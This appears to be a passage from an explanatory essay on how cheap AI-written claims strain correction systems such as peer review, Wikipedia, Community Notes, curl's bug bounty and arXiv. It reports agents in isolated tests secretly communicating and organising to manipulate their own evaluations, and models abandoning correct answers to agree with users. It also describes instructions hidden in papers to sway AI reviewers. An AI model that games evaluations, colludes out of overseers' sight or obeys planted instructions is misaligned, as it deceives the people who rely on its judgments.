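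The studies of models giving in used systems from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may give in less. But the problem the studies found undermines ordinary conversational repair. Bob's "Sundays?" is useful because Ann will probably keep her answer if it was right. When a model changes its answer, the user can't tell whether it has found a mistake or is only agreeing with her, so it is better for her to ask for a source and open it.

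Even a successful correction normally helps only one person. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. Some chatbots store notes from earlier chats, but only for the same user. If a thousand people receive the same false answer, each of them has to notice the error. Developers can use conversations and ratings to train a later model, but a user can't know whether her correction was included.

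Someone has to check corrections before developers can safely pass them on. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

### Wikipedia's quick deletions

On Wikipedia, one reader's correction changes the page for everyone, and other volunteers can undo it if it is wrong. They have less time for this when articles take seconds to write. Deleting an article normally requires a discussion that lasts about a week. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an AI-written article immediately if it shows signs that no human reviewed it. The rule lists three kinds of evidence:

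- text meant for the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- references to works that don't exist
- citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article about computing

This rule avoids much of the difficulty of recognising AI by its style, because each item on the list is a defect a reader can point to. In November 2025, the editors added a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026, they extended it to ban generating or rewriting article text with AI, except for light copyediting and translation.

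The signs on the list catch only careless cases. Wiki Education, a charity that runs Wikipedia-writing courses, ran an AI detector on the articles its participants had created since 2022. It reported in January 2026 that the detector had flagged 178 of them. Only 7% of these contained invented sources, but more than two-thirds included claims that the cited source didn't support. Someone has to read the cited source to find errors like those, just as someone had to read past the misspelling in the Seigenthaler article.

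### AI-written notes on X

On the social network X, volunteers correct posts through Community Notes. A volunteer proposes a note, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software learns from past ratings by fitting a simple formula:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

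Suppose left-wing raters find a note helpful and right-wing raters find it unhelpful. The last term accounts for that pattern, so the note gets little credit for helpfulness. If both groups find it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score rises. X generally displays a note when this score reaches 0.40.

A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* estimated that attaching a note to a post cut later reposts by 46%. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes proposed up to March 2025 were never published, and that the published ones often appeared after most people had seen the post.

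In July 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, while human volunteers continued to rate them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a three-month test in which an AI wrote 1,614 notes, and compares them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI's notes higher ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers compared only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post.

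Community Notes adapts well to AI because raters judge the note and do not need to trust its writer. But they judge whether the note is helpful, and a well-written one could earn high ratings from people who never open its sources. An AI that learned from those ratings might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. AI could also write more notes than the limited number of raters can assess.

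### Why three reviewers can be worth one

Scientific journals and conferences ask for corrections before publication. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who look for errors and advise on whether to publish it. Each reviewer misses many errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of the papers they sent to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper.

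Several reviewers can make up for each other's lapses, but only if they miss different errors. Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, an error gets past all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so together they catch 97.3%. If they all miss the same errors, together they catch 70%, no more than one reviewer would alone.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two checkers. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

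both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, both will miss 9% of all errors when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, about 17% when it is 0.36, and 30% when it is 1.

AI models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

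Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks.

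Human panels were about twice as independent by the same measure, though Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers. The test also counted the answer most people gave as correct, even though people disagree on many of its items. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore have been reasonable minority readings.

### Voting and pooling

Correlated errors harm majority voting more than they harm a search through the answers for a correct one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, so someone who could only count votes would do better to ask the best model. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so someone able to recognise a correct answer would gain a lot from seeing all 15.

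Peer review is partly a search for errors. A single reviewer who notices that a table doesn't add up can convince the editor, even if the other two missed it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, November 2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers catch separately and together. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important, then gave the papers to nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

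Pooling helped a great deal, but less than it would have if the systems had been independent. Multiplying their individual miss rates implies that about one error in 6,500 would get past all eleven, but seven in 100 did. Some of the eleven were the same model with different settings, which partly explains the overlap in what they missed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

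The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan before collecting the data) and about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the ones that worked. Nothing in the remaining text is false, so a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it's missing.

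Litvak did not measure false positives, which are comments that report an error where there is none. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 planted errors. Some of the others may have been about genuine flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. An editor who spent two minutes on each would need 12 hours for one paper. An AI could filter the list first, but it might share some blind spots with the systems that produced it.

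In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing with planted errors in eight fields. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models pooled caught 83.3%. They also put a review tool online for researchers. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false positives and trivial criticisms.

### How good are the criticisms?

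Experts have to read the criticisms to estimate how many are wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' actual reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which were given the pre-review manuscripts.

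| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, which probably helped because they could leave out their weaker points. Litvak's best system averaged 51 criticisms per paper, and a list that long may well contain a larger share of mistakes.

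The study also found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing in 21% of the comparisons between their comments, compared with 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for an AI and a human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched none raised by a human. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce the diversity of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all three would reduce it much more, because the three AI models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

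### AI on both sides of peer review

Reviewers are already using AI without this evidence. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that his company's detector had flagged 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-written and found some use of AI in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but when the company tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged none as entirely AI-written.

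A typical submission had about four reviews. If AI-written reviews were spread at random, about one paper in five would have received at least two of them. Two AI-written reviews would be more likely than two human ones to miss the same problems, but they would look like independent opinions to the editor.

Reviews with more AI text also gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as polish the wording. That is plausible, but reviewers in a hurry may be both more generous and more likely to use AI. ICLR (2025) requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for what it writes. The reviewer's signature then has the same weakness as a doctor's or a lawyer's, and the public usually doesn't know who the reviewer is.

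Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give favourable scores. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites cases at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 papers by researchers from 14 institutions, usually in white text or tiny letters. One author defended them as a trap for lazy reviewers. A single hidden sentence can influence every reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot, whereas a bribe or a flattering letter has to work on each human reviewer separately.

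In 2026, ICML's organisers hid instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used AI after promising not to. The instructions told any AI to include particular phrases in its review, and the organisers then searched for those phrases. They rejected 497 papers whose authors included a reviewer caught this way. Reviewers who broke their promise could therefore lose their own submissions, as a dishonest seller loses a deposit.

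Invented references show how little reviewers check. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported at least 100 of them in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, another major AI conference, had accepted after review. Software can easily look up references, which is tedious for people, so this check should be automatic. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, supports automated checks that extend what human reviewers can do, but warns against using them as a general test of quality. A fake reference is a definite fault, but a paper that passes every automated check can still be wrong, and a good paper can fail some.

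A more modest use of AI resembles Bob's "Sundays?". Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the computer scientist James Zou and others offered AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews. The AI pointed out comments in a draft review that were vague or seemed mistaken, and the reviewer decided what, if anything, to change. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), the paper on that experiment, reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

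### Can AI tell good research from bad?

Reviewers also have to judge whether a piece of research is worth doing, which is harder to test because experts disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements with a partner, and score the proposals again. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which someone was confident that one was clearly better. On these pairs, other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

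With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. A reader commenting on LessWrong, an online forum, calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information. Answers were also scored against other experts' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded.

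The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time before discussion and 68% of the time after it, though the second figure covers only confident judgments. Some of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, an error that discussion corrects well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with that preference would be a poor judge of human papers, and would probably be too lenient with papers written by a similar model.

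Using a team of agents doesn't obviously help. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a recent paper and propose inexpensive follow-up experiments, working either alone or in teams running on the same model. The teams' proposals were no better on average.

### Rules for research by machines

If AI agents both write and review papers, the rules of peer review may have to change. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, proposes several new ones. The first is a system of review credits, which an agent's operator would earn for adequate reviews and spend to submit papers. Longer or harder papers would require more credits. At present, researchers review mostly out of professional duty, which an agent doesn't have.

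Törnberg acknowledges that operators might submit superficial reviews or collude to approve each other's, and that the credits might keep newcomers out. He suggests reviewing the reviews. Checking every review would never end, because each check would need its own check, but a journal could check a random sample. If each paper needs three reviews and the journal checks a fifth of those, a fifth of the checks, and so on, the total is 3 / (1 − 0.2), or 3.75 reviews per paper.

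The journal would still need a way to recognise a good review. It could use Litvak's method of planting a few errors in some manuscripts, and credit only the reviewers who find them. Authors would have to agree to the changes, and agents might learn to look for the kinds of errors that journals plant. But the journal could easily identify a reviewer that missed nine out of ten planted errors, however fluent its reports.

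Törnberg also wants journals to choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer would record its opinion before seeing the others'. The evidence for mixing model families is divided. Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 models by reading their internal signals, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the signals. Each model's accuracy mattered more. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

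Those results are about agreement, and they suggest choosing the most accurate reviewers over the most varied when deciding whether to accept a paper. The pooled results of Litvak and of Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence about finding errors, and they favour variety. A journal could reasonably use several different models to search for errors, then have a human or the most reliable model available decide which of the reported errors are real.

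Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The journal would ask two AI reviewers separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both reviewers accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both reject the true statement and accept the false one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

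Choosing reviewers from different operators may matter more for preventing collusion. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to work in isolation, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Reviewers that could contact the agents whose papers they judged would have a similar opportunity to collude. If the reviewers came from different operators, an investigator could at least compare the operators' separate records.

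Editors would keep their authority only while their decisions held up, and authors could appeal to someone independent. Törnberg warns that performance scores could reward editors for conformity, and that an appeal is of little use if the second judge shares the first's biases. Shared biases are quite likely if both judges run on the same model.

His last main proposal for publishing is a record that journals keep revising. Each claim would have a current status as well as a publication date, and a correction would carry through to later papers that relied on the claim. AI readers already need something like this. In a 2025 study, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess each of 217 papers 30 times. All the papers had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned this. Human readers often miss retractions too, but they can see a notice if the journal's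 page has one, while a model may have learned the paper from a copy without the notice.

A revisable record could also attract frivolous challenges, especially from agents that earn rewards for making them, so someone would have to decide which deserve a reply. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses many of these rules. He proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules to see which group corrects more errors. Until someone runs those experiments, his proposals rest mostly on studies of human institutions.

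## The cost of producing a claim

Journals have rarely needed rules against frivolous challenges, because a plausible challenge takes a researcher hours to write. Similar effort has protected courts, employers and software projects, though no one designed it to. The effort behind a claim was evidence about the person making it, and it also kept the number of claims low enough for other people to check.

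### What a careful letter is worth

Michael Spence (1973) explained how effort can be evidence in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see what the applicant has done, such as finishing a degree. The act is evidence if it is a costly signal, which is informative because it takes less effort for competent or honest people than for others.

Suppose a careful application letter adds $30 to an applicant's expected earnings. A good programmer understands the job, so writing the letter takes $10 worth of her time. A bad one would have to spend $50 worth of time working out what the employer wants, so he doesn't write one. If AI reduces the cost to $1 for both, both send a letter.

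Real signals are noisier. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are good, and 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones write a careful letter. The employer receives 18 careful letters from good applicants and 8 from bad ones, so a careful letter raises the chance that its writer is good from 20% to 69%. Once 90% of each group write one, the employer receives 18 from good applicants and 72 from bad ones. The chance returns to 20%, and a careful letter no longer helps the employer choose, even if the letters are better written than before.

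### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this collapse on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short digital jobs. They studied 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. A language model scored applications from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they addressed the particular job. The researchers estimated each applicant's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

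| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average score for the letter | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a better letter | $26 | $15 |

A "better letter" is one that scored a standard deviation higher. The last two rows use applications from after March 26, 2024, by which point workers had enough time to adopt the new tools.

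Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the quality of the letter no longer predicted the rating. Freelancer.com had also introduced its own AI writing tool. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Workers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to do good work, but employers couldn't see how much time they had spent.

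Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers' visible records, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little else to judge them by. The overall economic loss was only about 1%, because employers got worse workers but paid them less. The simulation is more extreme than the real market was in 2024, when a better letter was still worth $15.

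The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed for empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that under some conditions AI makes differences in skill easier to see. That could happen if the people who are best at the job are also best at using AI to describe their work. On Freelancer.com, AI seems to have made those differences harder to see.

### When claims outnumber checkers

The effort of writing claims used to limit how many reviewers received, even when a claim's style was no guide to its quality. Suppose reviewers can properly check 120 reports a week and 300 arrive. They can spend 40% of the usual time on each report, or check 120 properly and leave 180 unread. If 12 of the 300 matter and the reviewers choose which 120 to check at random, they will find about five of the 12. Worthless reports therefore do harm even if nobody believes them, because they take up time that reviewers could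 spend on the reports that matter.

Public consultations were receiving mass-produced comments before generative AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using automated software. Much of the mass-produced text followed templates, so officials could group similar comments and read one from each group.

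Language models can word the same argument in many different ways. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people he tested couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew them. An agency is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, but someone has to read all thousand comments to find out that they contain only a few arguments.

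The hallucinated citations in Charlotin's database had a similar cost, because an opponent or a judge had to search for cases that didn't exist.

### curl's bug bounty

The best-documented flood of claims hit curl, a free program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost 30 years, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019, the project began a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Over nearly seven years, the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

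A made-up flaw described in plausible technical language takes a minute to generate but can take a long time to disprove. More than 15% of the flaws reported to curl used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. By early May of that year, curl had received 32 reports, and two were real while six were obvious AI inventions, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for May 9, 2025.

Stenberg tried other remedies first. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped answering it honestly after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

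Two months later, the invented flaws had almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were genuine, as before the AI flood. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

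That isn't quite right, because curl had stopped paying bounties a month before the improvement began. But his view has some support. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. HackerOne, which hosts curl's reports, also found that other projects paying bounties had not seen a meaningful increase in reports during curl's worst year, so money can't be the whole explanation.

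Google's experience suggests that people who may win thousands of dollars still have a reason to submit poor guesses, even when better tools are available. Its bounty for open-source software paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. In March 2026, Google began requiring stronger proof because many AI-generated reports contained hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In October, it stopped accepting most reports until 2027 because the "vast majority" of automated ones were invalid, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

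### When the reports are right

AI has found flaws in curl that people missed for years. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's AI scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer. By late November, curl had confirmed 81 flaws that year, nearly as many as the bounty had found in total.

These reports were harder to deal with than the invented ones, and by May curl was receiving more than one a day. Maintainers only have to disprove a false report, but when a report is true they have to patch the code, find out when the mistake entered it, and publish a warning. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

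So curl stopped accepting security reports for July. Stenberg kept serving companies that pay for support and thought worried users might sign up, but none did (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). He also expected a month's backlog to arrive on the day he reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week, and one identified a genuine flaw (*Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026). Perhaps many of the missing reports weren't worth saving, or the people who would have sent them had moved on to other projects. It is too soon to know whether attackers took advantage of the pause.

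Since October 26, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* how anyone can dispute the team's verdicts. But public reports also let attackers learn about minor flaws earlier.

In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Users would never run into most of the problems, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing.

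### What arXiv stopped accepting

Scientists share papers on the server arXiv before peer review. Volunteers screen submissions but don't review them as a journal would. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reports that authors have to supply proof of acceptance. Review articles and position papers are especially easy to generate because they need no experiment. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

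The rule saves work for arXiv's volunteers by relying on journal and conference reviewers. Those reviewers are overloaded too, and they sometimes have AI do the reviewing, as ICLR's reviews showed. The rule also delays a good survey by an unknown author until a journal has accepted it.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. A university email address used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An endorsement is easy to get for a student whose supervisor posts there every month, but much harder for someone at a small university where nobody in the field has posted before, even if their paper is good.

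A third rule, announced in May, punishes carelessness instead of restricting who can post. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable signs that nobody checked the AI's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover AI note to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A section chair must confirm the penalty, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. An honest newcomer loses nothing under this rule, and software can look for these signs. But research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

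The ban will also miss most bad papers. The Next Web cites a study in which one paper in 277 contained an invented reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Despite this tenfold rise, more than 99% of papers had no invented references, including any whose authors used AI carelessly but checked the references.

### People who couldn't afford the effort

Writing was never an equally good test of everyone, because for some people the effort was a barrier that had little to do with whether they were right. A skilled programmer in Pakistan may write poor English, and a tenant with a good defence may not know how to put it in legal form.

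*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same writing tool on Freelancer.com and found that applicants' access to it made employers more likely to respond. The letters of weaker writers improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI mainly helped weaker applicants' letters, but those applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters barely weigh. Recruiters who knew applicants were using AI placed more value on excellent letters written by people.

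An individual applicant can gain from using AI even as cover letters become less useful to everyone. Whether the market as a whole gains depends on what the bad letters were hiding. In a large experiment with an older writing aid that corrected spelling and grammar in résumés, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that employers were 8% more likely to hire applicants who got the help, and were no less satisfied with them. The corrections apparently made it easier to see what applicants could do. Generating a letter that shows understanding of a job the applicant hasn't read about properly makes that harder to see.

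Making writing easier can matter more in court, where people who can't prepare a filing may lose by default. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a Californian who couldn't afford a lawyer for her appeal against eviction, used AI to prepare it and won, avoiding about $55,000 in penalties. One success doesn't show how often this happens, and people without lawyers also account for most of the American filings with hallucinated citations. But any new way of screening claims, now that writing them takes less effort, should be judged partly by whether it would have stopped her appeal.

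### Charging for claims

The obvious replacement is a submission fee. Suppose a project pays $500 for a genuine flaw. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth $25 on average to the person submitting it, and a well-tested report with a 60% chance is worth $300. A $30 fee makes the guess unprofitable but leaves the good report profitable.

Fees work less well in practice than in the example. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims in 2013, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged bad claims. Someone owed £500 in wages is unlikely to pay £390 to claim it, even with a strong case. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they stopped people from enforcing their rights.

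Stenberg considered charging people to report flaws and decided against it. International payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Since curl no longer pays rewards, it would also be asking volunteers to pay to help.

A refundable deposit is fairer because it costs honest people less. With a $30 deposit that the project returns for every valid report, the guesser expects to lose $28.50 and the careful researcher $12. Like the deposits in Lei and colleagues' market, it still shuts out people who can't spare the money and needs a judge whom both sides trust. The project is not an ideal judge if it keeps the deposits from rejected reports, because it then gains money by rejecting them.

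### Computational postage

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor (1992) proposed requiring computation, rather than money, to send an email. The sender's computer must first solve a puzzle that takes several seconds, and the recipient's computer can check the solution almost instantly. A ten-second puzzle barely affects someone who sends 20 emails a day, but it limits a spammer to 8,640 a day per processor.

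Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that spammers who had hijacked other people's computers could solve any puzzle that ordinary senders would tolerate. Such puzzles suit AI-written claims even less well. If an hour on one processor costs five cents, a ten-second puzzle costs about a seventieth of a cent. To match the cost of $50 of a reviewer's time, the puzzle would have to take 1,000 processor-hours. A company could rent enough processors to finish in minutes, while a student with an eight-processor laptop would wait more than five days.

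Computational postage also doesn't separate true claims from false ones. Spence's signal worked because it was easier for good applicants to acquire, but a puzzle takes the same work whether the attached report is excellent or invented. Postage can reduce the number of nearly worthless messages, but an institution needs another way to choose among plausible claims.

### Quotas

A limit on the number of claims each person can make forces them to choose their best. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead scientist, after receiving more than 40 from one scientist in a single round. Few scientists apply more than six times a year, but the rule does exclude some good ideas from anyone who has more than six.

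The quota works because scientists apply through institutions that can identify them. Stenberg would like HackerOne to limit how often each account can submit, but this would do little to stop people who open a new account after every ban. Without persistent identities, a quota mostly restrains people who follow the rules. Törnberg's review credits would have the same weakness.

### Tests that AI can't pass for you

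An employer can replace the letter with a live test, such as an interview. Interviewing every applicant used to be too expensive, but AI has started to change that. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both cases. They made 12% more job offers after AI interviews, and the people hired after those interviews were more likely to still be in the job a month later.

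This is good evidence that AI can make checking cheaper without making it worse, at least for jobs that consist of talking. A live test disadvantages people who stammer or freeze under pressure, though with an AI interviewer a parent can at least take it at ten in the evening. An applicant in a remote interview may also be getting answers from another AI.

For a software flaw, the equivalent is a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw happen. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for one, along with a proposed patch and a first paragraph written by a human. AI tools now produce good reproducers after a prompt or two, so a good reproducer no longer shows that the reporter worked hard. It can still show that the flaw is real, because a reproducer for an invented flaw will fail when someone runs it. But it doesn't show that the flaw matters. The scanner's 36 ordinary bugs were mostly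 real problems with exaggerated labels.

AI can also screen written claims before a person sees them. Screening for signs of AI writing is the wrong test, since it would reject nearly all of curl's useful reports. It can also be unfair. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by foreign students taking an English test.

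Screening for whether the claim is true makes more sense. Suppose 15 of 300 reports are genuine, and an AI passes 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the rest. Reviewers who can handle 120 reports then receive about 42, but the AI rejects one or two that describe real flaws. If senders learn to write reports that pass the screen and half the false ones get through, reviewers receive 156, which is again more than they can handle. Senders whose own AI resembles the screening AI will learn this fastest.

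### When cheaper checking is enough

Whether cheaper checking can keep up depends on what happens to true claims as well as false ones. If N claims arrive each month, a share p of them are true, a false one takes f hours to reject, and a true one takes t hours to deal with, the total work is

N × [(1 − p)f + pt]

Suppose a small software project gets 20 reports of flaws a month, 5% of them real. Rejecting a false report takes two hours and fixing a real flaw takes ten, so the work takes 48 hours a month. If better AI doubles the number of reports and triples the share that are real, the work rises to 128 hours, even though the reports have improved. If every report also comes with a reproducer, and rejecting a false one then takes only half an hour, the total is still 77 hours. It returns to about where it started, at 47 hours, only if AI also halves the repair time.

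These invented numbers match the order of events at curl, where maintainers first got fewer junk reports and then ran out of time to fix real flaws. Anthropic's scanner suggests patches, but Stenberg found that most needed more human work. A company that sends 45 findings at once could reasonably pay for some of that work, since it knows best how many more are coming.

Easier checking is most likely to be enough when a machine can settle the matter, as with a citation, a sum or whether a program crashes. It helps least with claims about events that left no record. A model wrote a witness statement to the Philadelphia police in seconds, but if the statement had reached a detective, she would have had to go to the street and knock on doors to check it.

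## Truthfulness standards written for AI

The false tip to the Philadelphia police accused nobody, and no professional had signed it, so defamation law and licensing rules did not apply. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed rules for AI that the tip would have clearly violated. The model claimed to have seen someone near a street where it had never been, and any comparable system could have recognised that as false. Under these rules, nobody would have had to prove that the model meant to deceive the police or that the tip did damage.

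### Truthful or honest?

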